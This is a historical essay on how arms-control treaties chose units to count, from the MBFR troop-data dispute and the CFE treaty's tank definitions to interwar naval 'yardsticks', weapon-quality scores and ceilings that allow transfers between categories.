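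| | With the Pact's figures | With NATO's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pact ground troops | 805,000 | about 960,000 |
| NATO ground troops | about 791,000 | about 791,000 |
| Pact lead | about 14,000 | about 170,000 |
| Pact cut to reach 700,000 | 105,000 | more than 260,000 |
| NATO cut to reach 700,000 | 91,000 | 91,000 |

Both columns use NATO's figure for its own troops, which follows from the 91,000-man cut that Brady reports. The number of disputed men was nearly as large as the Pact's lead, which NATO wanted to remove. If NATO had accepted the Pact's number, it would have conceded that the Pact had almost no lead, and the Pact could have reached the ceiling with a cut not much larger than NATO's.

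### Who counts as a soldier

Brady's explanation is that the two sides used different counting rules. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone who did a job that normally belongs to ground forces. The difference matters when armies use soldiers for civilian work. Suppose two armies each need 100,000 people, and one puts all of them in uniform while the other hires 15,000 civilians as cooks, builders and mechanics. NATO's rule counts 100,000 soldiers in the first army and 85,000 in the second. The Pact's rule might exclude the 15,000 soldiers doing those jobs in the first army, which would make the counts equal.

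American estimates included many people of this kind. CIA's *Assessed Manpower of Warsaw Pact Forces in the NATO Guidelines Area, 1983* (1984) covered all active-duty servicemen in uniform except naval personnel, and included everyone on a unit's rolls, whether or not they were present on a given day. That year the analysts added troops who worked in military shops, officers' clubs, sports organizations and bands. These additions and a new estimate for local commandants' offices raised the Soviet total by about 9,100. The analysts also found two more East German construction units, with 1,650 men.

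The total was 992,000 Pact ground troops, and only about half served in divisions, the large formations that do most of the fighting. The other half included the depots, schools, staffs and building units where the two rules were most likely to produce different counts. When both sides updated their figures for January 1980, the gap was again about 150,000, which fits a difference in rules better than random error.

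This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the American method had weaknesses too. Analysts identified units, assumed a strength for each and added up the results. In 1983 they put Soviet infantry divisions at 85 percent of their wartime strength and tank divisions at 90 percent. If both shares were five points lower, the estimate of 280,500 men in Soviet divisions would fall by about 16,000. The analysts had just lowered their figure for those divisions by 11,800, partly because they learned that a reorganization had added fewer men than they had assumed. That correction was nearly as large as the 13,000-man American withdrawal NATO was then offering. The analysts also warned that they might be counting some support troops twice, or including civilians.

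The estimates had been changing since the talks began. Within two months of the opening session, the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency revised them, citing new evidence and better methods (CIA 1973). NATO governments also sometimes disagreed. American delegates to one alliance meeting had instructions, found in the CIA's files, to record a reservation if the others voted for totals well above those the meeting had approved in June.

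### Why NATO wanted the numbers first

NATO refused to sign until both sides agreed on how many troops the Pact had. According to Brady, this was because without a starting number nobody could calculate how many men had to leave to reach the ceiling, or check afterwards whether the Pact was staying under it. The Pact answered that NATO was using the question to delay the talks and to learn how Pact forces were organized. When NATO asked for figures on each division, the Pact pointed out that NATO could not promise they would settle the matter.

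*MBFR Options* (Hill 1983), a paper prepared for the White House, shows how hard it was to check troop numbers. Intelligence agencies had "no direct means of counting men". They were confident that they would notice new or returning combat units large enough to threaten NATO, but they might miss several tens of thousands of extra men spread among existing units. They were least confident in their estimates of non-combat troops, who made up about a quarter of Pact ground forces, or roughly 250,000 men on the 1983 estimate. Inspections would help only modestly, because an inspector can confirm how a unit is organized but has to estimate most of the total indirectly.

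Exceeding a ceiling of 700,000 men by 50,000, or about 7 percent, probably would not have decided a war. The political damage could have been greater, since each government would have had to defend a treaty whose central number it couldn't confirm. American officials also worried that troops who went home would be politically impossible to send back, even if the Pact cheated. A first cut without agreed data might lead Congress and the allies to press for more such cuts.

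The paper set out three courses. First, the United States could keep its demand for agreed data before signing. Second, it could sign, inspect, and cut only once the inspections had produced an agreed number. Third, it could let both superpowers make a small first withdrawal and settle the data afterwards. The objection to the second was that Moscow would dismiss it as a way for the West to prove its own figures. West Germany favored the third because it wanted visible progress on arms control before new American nuclear missiles arrived that autumn. In late 1985 NATO dropped the demand for agreed data before a first withdrawal, but asked in return for frequent inspections, which the Pact would not accept.

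An American fact sheet, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Arms Control Negotiations Fact Sheet* (1987), called the talks "deadlocked" and said they should end once new ones began. The data dispute was the main obstacle, but neither side had badly needed a treaty. Moscow had its wider conference, and by 1981, Brady noted, the pressure on Washington to bring troops home had eased. To agree on troop numbers, one side would have had to admit it had been wrong or dishonest for years, and a treaty offered too little to justify that.

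### What a headcount left out

Even a perfect count of soldiers would have been a poor guide to the danger NATO feared. A briefing by the CIA (1976) gave these totals for Central Europe:

| | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Pact lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 790,000 | 950,000 | 20% |
| Tanks | 9,000 | 18,400 | 104% |

An equal ceiling on soldiers would have removed the Warsaw Pact's lead in men, but its larger lead in tanks would have depended on whatever other rules the parties added. The Pact was also adding tanks during the talks. In Hansard, Frederick Mulley, the British defence secretary, estimated that it had added about 1,000 in the area since 1973.

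NATO's first proposal covered tanks as well as soldiers. It asked the Soviet Union to withdraw a tank army, with 68,000 men and 1,700 tanks, while 29,000 Americans went home and left their equipment behind. The tanks were about 19 percent of the 9,100 that CIA (1974) attributed to Soviet forces in the area. Since American soldiers could fly back to equipment already in Germany, a headcount would have shown a cut that the United States could reverse in days. Soviet troops could return even more easily, by road and rail from the western Soviet Union. Some Western critics therefore thought that an equal ceiling in Central Europe would favor the Pact at any level.

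In December 1975 NATO offered to withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads, 54 F-4 aircraft that could carry nuclear bombs and 36 Pershing ballistic missile launchers, as well as the 29,000 men, in return for the withdrawal of the tank army. The offer had no common unit, so each government had to judge for itself how many tanks a warhead was worth. The offer did not break the deadlock, and in December 1979 NATO postponed all discussion of armaments to a later phase. The Pact had wanted the deal to include weapons from the start, provided that departing troops took their equipment with them.

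The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* recommended "a new unit of account to replace the current focus on manpower" and an area covering all of Europe. The CFE negotiators made both changes.

### Tanks need a counting rule too

NATO and the Warsaw Pact still disagreed over data after the switch to counting equipment. In November 1988 NATO published its count of forces in Europe, and at the end of January 1989 the Pact published its own. NATO said the Pact had 51,500 tanks to its own 16,424. The Pact said it had 59,470 and NATO had 30,690. The Pact's count of NATO's tanks was 87 percent higher than NATO's, a much bigger relative gap than the one over soldiers.

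NATO proposed that both sides reduce to 95 percent of NATO's level. According to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*, the Pact would have had to remove 44 tanks for each NATO tank by NATO's figures, and 20 by the Pact's. Part of the difference between the two sets of figures came from counting procedures, and Nash's *The Chart Page*, a feature in an American air force magazine, gives the treatment of stored equipment as an example. The Pact had also claimed "rough parity" overall, but American officials disputed this because its tables included forces outside Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*.

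This time the data did not block the talks. Both sets of figures put the Pact far ahead in tanks, so the argument was over how much it should give up, not whether it was ahead. The Soviet leadership also wanted a result. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze had warned that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*, and Moscow had already announced that it would cut 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. In Hansard (1989), the British minister Archie Hamilton said that the two alliances still had to agree on common definitions and counting rules, which they later did in the treaty.

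### The five ceilings and their definitions

The treaty text at FAS divides the parties into two groups by alliance and sets the same ceilings for both in the area from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains.

| Class | Total per group | Of which in active units | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | Tracked armoured vehicles of at least 16.5 metric tons, with a gun of at least 75 mm that can turn full circle |
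| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | Armoured troop carriers, infantry fighting vehicles, and other armoured vehicles of at least 6 tons with a gun of at least 75 mm |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 17,000 | Guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of at least 100 mm |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | No separate limit | Armed fixed-wing aircraft and their reconnaissance and electronic warfare versions |
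| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | No separate limit | Helicopters with guided weapons and an integrated aiming system |

An inspector can apply most of the definitions of ground equipment by measuring, weighing and looking at the vehicle. The drafters also closed obvious gaps. A tracked vehicle of 15 tons with a 76 mm gun is too light to be a tank, but it counts as a "heavy armament combat vehicle", and each group can have only 1,500 of those. A wheeled vehicle that enters service later counts as a tank if it meets the other tests for one.

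The weight in these definitions excludes fuel, crew and ammunition, although the Washington drafters had included ammunition in a warship's tonnage. It also excludes removable reactive armour, the explosive blocks that crews attach to a tank to weaken incoming warheads, so a crew can make a tank much harder to destroy without changing its treaty weight. This rarely matters for tanks, because nearly all of them weigh far more than 16.5 tons and the treaty doesn't limit their total weight.

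The weapons counted as artillery vary more. A 120 mm mortar that a small truck can tow counts as one piece, as does an American launcher that fires twelve 227 mm rockets, but an 82 mm mortar doesn't count.

The treaty also limits each group to 740 bridge-laying vehicles in active units. These vehicles are not weapons, but they help an army cross rivers and advance quickly, so the limit suggests that the drafters feared a fast offensive. The treaty has no ceiling on soldiers. Its parties promised to negotiate one, and in 1992 they signed a separate, politically binding agreement in which each country set its own limit.

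### Storage behind a fence

Nuclear treaties left stored warheads out, but the CFE Treaty counts almost everything a party holds in the area, whether in active units or in storage. The exceptions include items still in the factory, museum pieces and equipment awaiting export or disposal. A sublimit within each total caps the items in active units, and the rest must be kept at declared storage sites.

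The treaty requires a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high around each of these sites, with no more than three gates for equipment. A site can't contain a firing range or a combat unit. Equipment that a party stores anywhere else counts as active, so moving tanks there doesn't free any room under the sublimit.

A party that wants to remove more than a few items from storage, other than for repairs, must give 42 days' notice and say where they are going. Each group can have at most 550 tanks out of storage this way at one time, and usually has to return them within another 42 days. A group with 16,500 active tanks and 3,500 in storage can therefore legally bring out about one in six of its stored tanks. Breakout is still possible, but a government that emptied its sites faster would give an early and visible warning, since each site has at most three gates to watch.

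### Declaring first and checking afterwards

CFE handled data almost the way Washington had considered for MBFR in 1983. Each party declared its holdings when it signed, and other parties' inspectors checked the declarations after the treaty took effect. A party could receive another's figures without accepting them. For the first 120 days, while inspectors checked the starting figures, each party could destroy equipment at no more than two sites at a time.

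Each party had to cut at least the difference between its declared holdings and the maximum it had set for itself. A party could reduce its cut by declaring too few tanks, but inspectors might then find the undeclared ones. A tank is harder to hide than a soldier because it needs a building, fuel, and mechanics, while a soldier can just change clothes. This is probably why CFE did not need an agreed starting number. NATO's negotiators in the 1970s had no comparable way to check how many men were left after a cut.

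The parties had 40 months to finish the cuts, with a quarter due after 16 months and 60 percent after 28. Inspectors could watch the destruction, and the host could not refuse them. FAS's *Protocol on Procedures Governing* the reduction of equipment required a party to present each tank with its hull, turret and main gun, including the barrel and breech, so it could not hand over an empty hull and keep the gun. By 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 52,000 items.

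### An old tank counts the same as a new one

The CFE treaty counts a Soviet T-55 and an American M1A1 as one battle tank each. The T-55 dates from the 1950s and has a 100 mm gun. The M1A1 entered service in the mid-1980s with a 120 mm gun, much better armour and sights that find targets in the dark. Soviet officers had complained about this way of comparing forces. Defence minister Dmitry Yazov told a Warsaw Pact meeting that the Pact had about 30,000 more tanks but that NATO's were better, and that the Americans "put quantity first", according to a record at RRCHNM, an American archive on the events of 1989. Marshal Akhromeyev had objected to throw-weight for a similar reason, because it left out accuracy, where the Americans led.

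Because the treaty treats all tanks alike, a party that has to scrap some will scrap its worst. NATO countries did this together. Suppose Country A has 1,000 modern tanks and a limit of 800, and Country B has 500 old tanks and a limit of 500. Country A can give 200 modern tanks to Country B, which then scraps 200 old ones, so both countries meet their limits without scrapping any modern tanks.

| | Modern tanks left | Old tanks left | Total |
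|---|---|---|---|
| A scraps 200 of its own tanks | 800 | 500 | 1,300 |
| A gives 200 tanks to B, which scraps 200 old ones | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 |

The count falls by 200 either way, but in the second case the alliance loses no modern tanks. The treaty allowed this by letting one member of a group take over part of another's obligation to destroy equipment. The United States and Germany passed M60 and Leopard 1 tanks to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which scrapped American M47s and M48s from the early Cold War. Much of the equipment Germany destroyed was Soviet-built and inherited from the East German army in 1990. NATO's tanks were therefore better on average after the cuts.

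The ceiling did not restrict modernization either. A party could replace a T-55 with a new tank, in an active unit or in storage, without using more of its limit. The same thing had happened under the naval treaties, when a ton of new warship gave more fighting power than a ton of old warship. Drafters could have scored each weapon for quality, but that had its own problems, and a plain count was much easier to check.

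The Soviet army also gained from the treaty's exclusions. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where the ceilings did not apply. A country could meet its reduction obligation only with equipment that was in the area at signature, so the weapons already moved were neither counted nor scheduled for destruction. After Western protests, Moscow promised separately to destroy some of them. The treaty also exempted armoured vehicles in police and internal security forces, but it counted infantry fighting vehicles above the first 1,000 that a country gave to such forces.

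Despite these gaps, the ceilings cut deeply into the lead that had worried NATO. The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* describes steep reductions in Soviet forces and little effect on NATO's, and says this would have been inconceivable had the Cold War not been nearly over. The choice of unit was therefore probably not the only cause. Tanks were easier to define and inspect than soldiers, but the Soviet government also accepted far larger cuts than NATO's, something it had resisted for most of the MBFR talks in Vienna.

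Russia suspended its participation in the treaty on 12 December 2007. Britain's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2016) notes that the other parties received no Russian data after that. Russia withdrew on 7 November 2023, and the NATO parties responded by suspending their own participation. Almost all the other parties have since done the same, so the ceilings no longer restrict any major army.

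## Weighting each weapon by its quality

If a treaty counts an old tank and a new one equally, as CFE does, an obvious correction is to score each weapon for quality and limit the total score. Governments have considered this since at least 1921, when Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, asked the General Board to define a "naval unit" and work out the relative strength of the five main navies. Two weeks later, Hughes requested a "Yardstick" to govern the coming talks (Braisted 1991, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*), and the Board answered in tons of capital ships.

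The idea returned because of a dispute over cruisers. In 1927 Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva to limit the ships that the Washington treaty had left out, but they failed to agree. The British still wanted at least 70 cruisers, many of them small ships with 6-inch guns, while the Americans wanted 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns. Britain's demand came to about 600,000 tons, twice what the US Navy's General Board had recommended. The British and American governments later accepted parity in principle, but they couldn't work out from tonnage alone how many small cruisers equalled a large one.

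### Hoover's yardstick

On 22 April 1929 the American diplomat Hugh Gibson suggested to a disarmament commission in Geneva a formula for converting cruisers into "equivalent tonnage" using their age, displacement and gun calibre. The next day Hoover (1929), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters that tonnage was only one of five or six factors and "does not represent the fighting strength of ships".

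According to TIME, Gibson was ready to give the details in confidence to any government that asked, but neither Britain nor Japan asked before the session closed. He may not have had a finished formula to show them. Price (1989) found in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* that Hoover asked for one in June, when he had Admiral Hilary Jones, the navy's leading negotiator, questioned confidentially.

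Jones proposed E = D × A × G, where E is a ship's battle efficiency, D is its displacement, A is a factor for age and G is a factor for guns. The age factor is 1 for a new ship and falls by 0.02 each year, so a cruiser keeps 60 percent of its value at twenty, when navies expected to replace it. Jones set G at 1 for 8-inch guns and 0.96 for 6-inch guns. He argued that the smaller gun was as effective at normal battle ranges and fired fast enough to deliver the same weight of shell.

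His claim about weight is plausible. Price gives nine shots a minute for the 6-inch gun and three for the 8-inch. A shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its calibre, so an 8-inch shell weighs about 2.4 times as much as a 6-inch one. At those rates the smaller gun fires about a quarter more weight per minute, but the larger gun has a longer range and pierces thicker armour.

The General Board considered the whole idea "unsound in principle", because a ship's value depends on the task the navy gives it. If the government insisted on a formula, the Board wanted it to count only displacement and age, so it left out G. Its age factor was A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K, where n is the ship's age in years and K is a constant. Braisted reports that the Board valued a twenty-year-old cruiser at half its original worth, so K is 972.

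| Age of cruiser | Jones's factor | The Board's factor, with K = 972 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 10 years | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 15 years | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 20 years | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A 5,000-ton cruiser that is ten years old therefore counts as 4,000 tons under Jones's factor and 4,300 under the Board's. At twenty years it counts as 3,000 tons under Jones's and 2,500 under the Board's. The choice of curve mattered to Britain because most of its cruisers were already in service, while the United States had yet to build most of the cruisers it planned.

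### The test at the White House

On 11 September 1929 Hoover met the Board and told its secretary, Captain Ghormley, to apply the formula. The British had offered to limit themselves to fifty cruisers totalling 339,000 tons. Using age and displacement, Ghormley calculated that the United States could match this fleet with twenty-one heavy cruisers, its ten existing *Omaha* class ships and five new cruisers with 6-inch guns. Adding the gun factor reduced the number of new cruisers from five to four and a half.

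The gun factor made so little difference because a value of 0.96 takes only 4 percent off the counted tonnage of each ship with 6-inch guns. Britain would have had about 190,000 tons of these ships and the United States about 110,000. Ignoring age, the factor would take 7,600 tons off Britain's total and 4,400 off the American total, a difference of 3,200 tons, or about half of one 7,000-ton cruiser. Hoover took the result as the Board's agreement on what parity meant. The admirals replied that they had only confirmed his arithmetic, and it took until the evening to settle the wording.

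Jones and the Board did not tell the British which values they were using. Neither Braisted nor Price explains why, but secrecy helped the American bargaining position. Revealing a factor of 0.96 would have undermined the navy's demand for twenty-one heavy cruisers, since it meant the navy's own expert rated ships with smaller guns nearly as good. The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, valued big cruisers far more highly than that factor implied, and wrote to the American ambassador that they were "worth almost an infinity of smaller craft".

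### The exchange rate that entered the treaty

The 1930 London treaty kept to tonnage by category. Gibson had called this the "simplest, fairest, and most practical method" in the same speech that introduced the yardstick. The Board agreed, because the age and gun factors depended on values that somebody had to choose. By the time the conference opened, the two governments disagreed over only three American heavy cruisers, which they could bargain over without a general theory of naval strength. Henry Stimson, the secretary of state, spoke of the yardstick's "futility" during the conference. Jones replied that he had meant it only for particular building programs at a particular time.

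The bargain still needed an exchange rate. The treaty text at NavWeaps let the United States give up each of its last three heavy cruisers in return for 15,166 tons of cruisers with smaller guns. The rate had moved a long way from Jones's formula:

| Where the rate comes from | Tons of 6-inch cruiser for one 10,000-ton heavy cruiser |
|---|---|
| Jones's gun factor, 1929 | about 10,400 |
| American delegation's plan, January 1930 | about 11,700 |
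| London treaty, April 1930 | 15,166 |

If the United States made all three exchanges, its total would rise from 323,500 tons to 339,000, exactly the British figure. The negotiators evidently chose the rate to make the totals match rather than because they had agreed on what an 8-inch gun was worth.

Newspapers also briefly took up the yardstick. In January 1930 *The American Fleet*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Post, relayed a London *Daily Telegraph* correspondent's claim that a yardstick inquiry had put the American navy far ahead. The United States led the British Empire by 270 destroyers to 160, or 1.7 to 1, but its lead in destroyer torpedo tubes was larger, at 2,468 to 884, or 2.8 to 1. The claimed lead in naval aircraft was almost 6 to 1, though the original formula had not included aircraft.

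### Scoring a division

Armies also needed a way to add up unlike weapons. According to the Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017), the US Army's analysis agency developed its system, known as WEI/WUV, in the early 1970s. The letters stand for weighted equipment indices and weighted unit values. The calculation has four steps:

1. Analysts rate each weapon for firepower, mobility and ability to survive, relative to a standard weapon of the same class. The standard weapon scores 1.
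2. They multiply that index by the number of weapons and by a weight for the class, which expresses how much a tank matters compared with, say, a howitzer.
3. They add the results to get the unit's value.
4. They divide by the value of an American armoured division. The answer is the unit's size in armoured division equivalents, or ADEs.

The example below uses invented indices and weights. Division A is the American standard. Division B has the same number of tanks, but they are older, and it has more artillery.

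| Class (weight) | Division A | Points | Division B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks (100) | 300 at 1.2 | 36,000 | 300 at 0.8 | 24,000 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles (70) | 300 at 1.0 | 21,000 | 300 at 0.7 | 14,700 |
| Artillery (90) | 100 at 1.0 | 9,000 | 150 at 0.9 | 12,150 |
| Total | | 66,000 | | 50,850 |

Division B is worth 50,850 ÷ 66,000, or 0.77 ADEs. An analyst who believes that artillery decides modern battles might double its weight to 180. Division B's total then becomes 63,000 and the American division's 75,000, which raises Division B to 0.84 ADEs. For an army of forty such divisions, the new weight adds the equivalent of nearly three American armoured divisions, with no change in its weapons.

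Soviet staffs used a similar method. They took one weapon as the standard, gave every other weapon a coefficient of "combat potential" relative to it, and added up each side's potentials to calculate the "correlation of forces" in a sector. Western governments had to infer much of how the Soviets judged quality. In 1988 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, collected experts' opinions on how the Soviets compared the quality of the two alliances' forces.

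### Twice as good or twice as many

Both systems multiply quality by number, so a force can double its score either by doubling its tanks or by making each tank twice as good. In a formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, those two changes have different effects.

Suppose side A has A tanks, each of which destroys enemy tanks at rate a, and side B has B tanks with rate b. If every tank can fire at every enemy tank, side B loses aA tanks per hour and side A loses bB. By Lanchester's square law, aA² − bB² then stays constant throughout the battle, so the winner is the side with the larger value of quality (a or b) times the square of its number of tanks.

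In the next table, side A fights 1,000 enemy tanks of quality 1, whose strength under the square law is 1,000,000.

| Side A's choice | Score (quality × number) | Strength (quality × number²) | A's tanks left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tanks of quality 2 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 707 |
| 2,000 tanks of quality 1 | 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 1,732 |

Doubling a force's numbers makes it twice as strong as doubling its quality would. To offset an enemy with twice as many tanks, a side needs tanks four times as good.

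Suppose a treaty gives each side a ceiling of 1,000 points. Side A keeps 500 tanks of quality 2, and side B keeps 1,000 of quality 1. The scores are equal, but A's strength is 500,000 and B's is 1,000,000, so B destroys A's whole force and has about 707 tanks left. A would need about 707 tanks for an even fight, so the fair weight for each of its tanks is about 1.4 instead of 2.

A weight of 2 would be right if the two forces met on a narrow road where only a few tanks could fire at once. The extra tanks would have to wait behind them, so a force's strength would be the quality of its tanks times their number. Real battles fall somewhere between the two cases, depending on terrain, range and tactics, so a negotiator who accepts a weight also accepts an assumption about how the next war will be fought.

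Mixed forces make weighting harder. Analysts developed a method that values each weapon by the value of the enemy weapons it can destroy, and solves for both sides' values together. An anti-tank missile is then worth a great deal against an army full of tanks and very little against infantry. The weight of one party's weapons could therefore change because the other party bought new weapons.

### The argument over Europe in the 1980s

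The Pact's lead of about two to one in tanks made the balance in Europe look grim for NATO. The Heritage Foundation's *Checking Soviet Armor's Threat to NATO* (1988) credited the Soviet Union with "more than twice as many tanks as all of NATO". Scoring weapons by quality narrowed the gap. In *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe* (1982), the American political scientist John Mearsheimer put the Pact's lead in ADEs at about 1.2 to 1 before mobilization and expected it to stay below 2 to 1 if NATO mobilized promptly.

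Mearsheimer then asked whether the Pact could concentrate enough force to break through, using the old rule that an attacker needs about three to one at the point of attack. Suppose the Pact has 60 ADEs and NATO has 40, with five in each of eight sectors. The Pact matches NATO in seven sectors and sends its remaining 25 to the eighth, where it leads by five to one. But if the terrain there has room for only ten attacking divisions at once, the lead at the front is two to one and the other divisions have to wait behind. The overall ratio is 1.5 to 1 in both cases. Mearsheimer argued that the terrain and the density of NATO's defences made a quick Soviet victory unlikely.

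His method was still static, since it compared forces before the fighting and applied a rule of thumb. Barry Posen and Joshua Epstein built dynamic models that followed a war day by day. Posen calculated how many ADEs NATO would need as attackers pushed bulges into its line, because each bulge lengthened the front NATO had to hold. His results depended heavily on assumptions about how many attackers were lost for each defender lost and how much aircraft helped. Epstein rejected both the three-to-one rule and Lanchester's equations, which don't account for retreat. In his model, a defender could give up ground to reduce its losses.

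The ratio of forces depends on when each side begins reinforcing. Suppose the Pact starts with 30 ADEs and adds two a day, and NATO starts with 25 and adds one a day. On day 10 the ratio is 50 to 35, or 1.4 to 1. If NATO begins reinforcing a week late, it has 28 on day 10, and the ratio is 1.8 to 1.

Mearsheimer answered that the dynamic models needed numbers nobody could know in advance. Eliot Cohen, in *Toward Better Net Assessment* (1988), criticized the optimists on both sides of that dispute for using weak data and paying too little attention to Soviet military skill, surprise and alliance politics. Military Strategy Magazine later published a related criticism, that most analyses of this kind, including Mearsheimer's, failed to start from actual policy, doctrine, force structures and plans. Thomson, a RAND analyst, complained in *An Unfavorable Situation* (1988) that people kept saying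 the balance was "better than other people think", a claim he considered empty.

By this stage the participants were arguing about the theory of land warfare, and the scores were only an input. The scores suit this role because an analyst can change a weight, rerun the calculation and publish both results, whereas a treaty has to contain one number.

### Why scores stayed out of the CFE treaty

*Effects of a CFE Treaty* (1990), a study by the Congressional Budget Office, used WEI/WUV scores to assess the treaty, although the treaty counted pieces of equipment. NATO had a strong reason to keep the scores out of the treaty. Suppose NATO's tanks averaged 1.2 points and the Pact's 0.8. An equal ceiling of 20,000 points would allow NATO about 16,700 tanks and the Pact 25,000, which would preserve the Pact's lead in numbers that NATO wanted to remove.

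Scores would also have restricted modernization, which a plain count does not. Replacing 1,000 tanks scored at 0.6 with 1,000 scored at 1.2 would use up another 600 points. This is the best argument for scoring, but the parties would have had to negotiate a score for every new model. They would also have had to revise existing scores repeatedly, because better ammunition can let a crew destroy more enemy tanks without changing anything an inspector can see.

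To defend the weight assigned to its tank, a government would also have to present evidence that armies keep secret, such as how well the armour resists particular shells and how often the gun hits at long range. An inspector can use a ruler to check that a gun is 75 mm, without needing any of this information.

START I did cap throw-weight, despite the disputes over telemetry and new missile types. So secrecy and changing technology don't by themselves keep a measure of quality out of a treaty.

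Throw-weight was workable because everything in the total was measured in kilograms. The negotiators had to decide which parts of a missile to weigh, but they never had to decide how many kilograms a more accurate guidance system was worth. Marshal Akhromeyev's argument about accuracy shows how much that choice would have mattered and which side it would have hurt. Effective compute, a proposed unit for AI, needs the kind of conversion that throw-weight avoided, because it multiplies training operations by a factor for better algorithms.

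Treaties have occasionally included a conversion, but only as a single negotiated number, such as the London treaty's 15,166 tons or the number of warheads that START I assigned to a bomber. Before signing, both governments could calculate exactly what they would give up under that number, and neither had to accept the other's theory of why it was right.

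## Setting one ceiling or several

Drafters who give each type of ship its own ceiling don't have to decide how many destroyers a heavy cruiser is worth. They have three options, whatever unit they count. They can set one total and let each party divide it as it likes, a right that negotiators call freedom to mix. They can set a separate ceiling for each category and allow no transfers between them. Or they can set a total with sublimits inside it.

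### France and the single tonnage

In February 1927 the United States invited the other four Washington powers to limit the ships that the 1922 treaty had left out. France declined. In a reply translated in *The Ambassador in France (Herrick) to the Secretary of State*, its foreign minister said each country should have a "global tonnage that it remains free to divide" according to its needs. In April, according to the Manawatu Times' *Britain Proposes Numerical Limit* (1927), the French delegate to a League of Nations disarmament commission said France wanted to decide for itself how many smaller ships of each kind to build. Britain, the United States and Japan preferred a separate limit for each category of ship.

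*Limitation of Navies*, on Papers Past, reports that Hugh Gibson argued for category limits at the London conference in January 1930. He said they let each nation know exactly what the others were planning, and that under a global total, uncertainty and fear would lead to competitive building. For example, 100,000 tons could be ten heavy cruisers or fifty submarines of 2,000 tons. A rival that had prepared for the cruisers would have the wrong fleet to fight the submarines.

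The French prime minister, André Tardieu, answered that categories suited the naval powers and a global tonnage suited countries with less important navies. He had a point, because a small total is hard to divide into useful categories. A country with a total of 60,000 tons might get a cruiser allowance of 8,000 tons, which is too little for one full-sized cruiser.

Britain and France had already tried to settle the matter between themselves in 1928. *The British Chargé (Chilton) to the Secretary of State* describes their plan to limit four classes: capital ships, large carriers, cruisers with guns above 6 inches, and submarines over 600 tons. *The French Chargé (Sartiges) to the Secretary of State* adds that other vessels would have no limit. The United States rejected the plan, which limited the heavy cruisers the Americans wanted but not the 6-inch cruisers the British wanted or small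 submarines useful for defending a coast.

### The ten percent clause

At London the French offered a compromise they called "transactional". Each power would declare a total and divide it among categories, and could then move a fixed share, perhaps ten percent, from one category to another after giving notice. Britain objected to making every category transferable. According to Papers Past's *Naval Armaments*, it wanted no transfers for battleships or carriers and only a limited transfer downwards from large cruisers. It was much more flexible about small cruisers and destroyers, and another report in Papers Past suggests that it would have considered a complete transfer between them.

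Henry Stimson made a different proposal for the Americans on cruisers, under which Britain and the United States could each choose to copy the other's cruiser fleet exactly. Britain could then give up small cruisers to go from 15 large ones to 18. Time's *Conference Brutal Parallels* noted that the British accepted shifts from large cruisers to small ones but did not respond to the idea of shifts the other way. The final treaty gave an option only to the United States, and only to shift from heavy cruisers to light ones.

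The treaty text at NavWeaps allows one general transfer of tonnage, between light cruisers and destroyers, of up to ten percent of the receiving category's ceiling.

| | Light cruiser ceiling | Most it can gain from destroyers | Destroyer ceiling | Most it can gain from light cruisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 143,500 | 14,350 | 150,000 | 15,000 |
| British Commonwealth | 192,200 | 19,220 | 150,000 | 15,000 |
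| Japan | 100,450 | 10,045 | 105,500 | 10,550 |

Britain could thus have built ten extra destroyers of 1,500 tons, or two extra cruisers of 7,000 tons with some tonnage to spare. American politics helped keep this freedom small. A *New York Times* correspondent warned during the conference that the Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty that allowed much latitude.

France, whose demand had led to the clause, never used it. France and Italy did not join the part of the treaty that contained the category ceilings, and Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) says both were busy designing new ships on the border between destroyer and cruiser. The three powers that did join had an escape clause that let any of them raise its tonnage in the categories concerned if building by an outside power threatened it. The other two could then make a proportionate increase.

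Britain accepted Tardieu's argument about small navies later that year. The Evening Post's *Naval Tonnage* (1930) reported that in December Britain agreed to let any navy of up to 100,000 tons in total transfer tonnage freely among surface ships. Submarines, the ships Britain most wanted to abolish, were excluded, so even a small navy could not use its whole allowance for them.

### From two ceilings to four

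American and Soviet negotiators had the same problem with missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union relied on large land-based missiles, while the United States spread its weapons among silos, submarines and aircraft. Before Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 November 1974, their officials had considered unequal ceilings that would allow the Soviet Union more launchers and the United States more MIRVed missiles.

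The two leaders chose equal numbers instead. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be launchers for MIRVed missiles. They agreed partly by dropping the hardest demands. The Americans wanted deep cuts in heavy Soviet missiles, but Brezhnev refused to discuss them as long as Ford would not discuss American nuclear weapons based in Europe, and Ford gave way.

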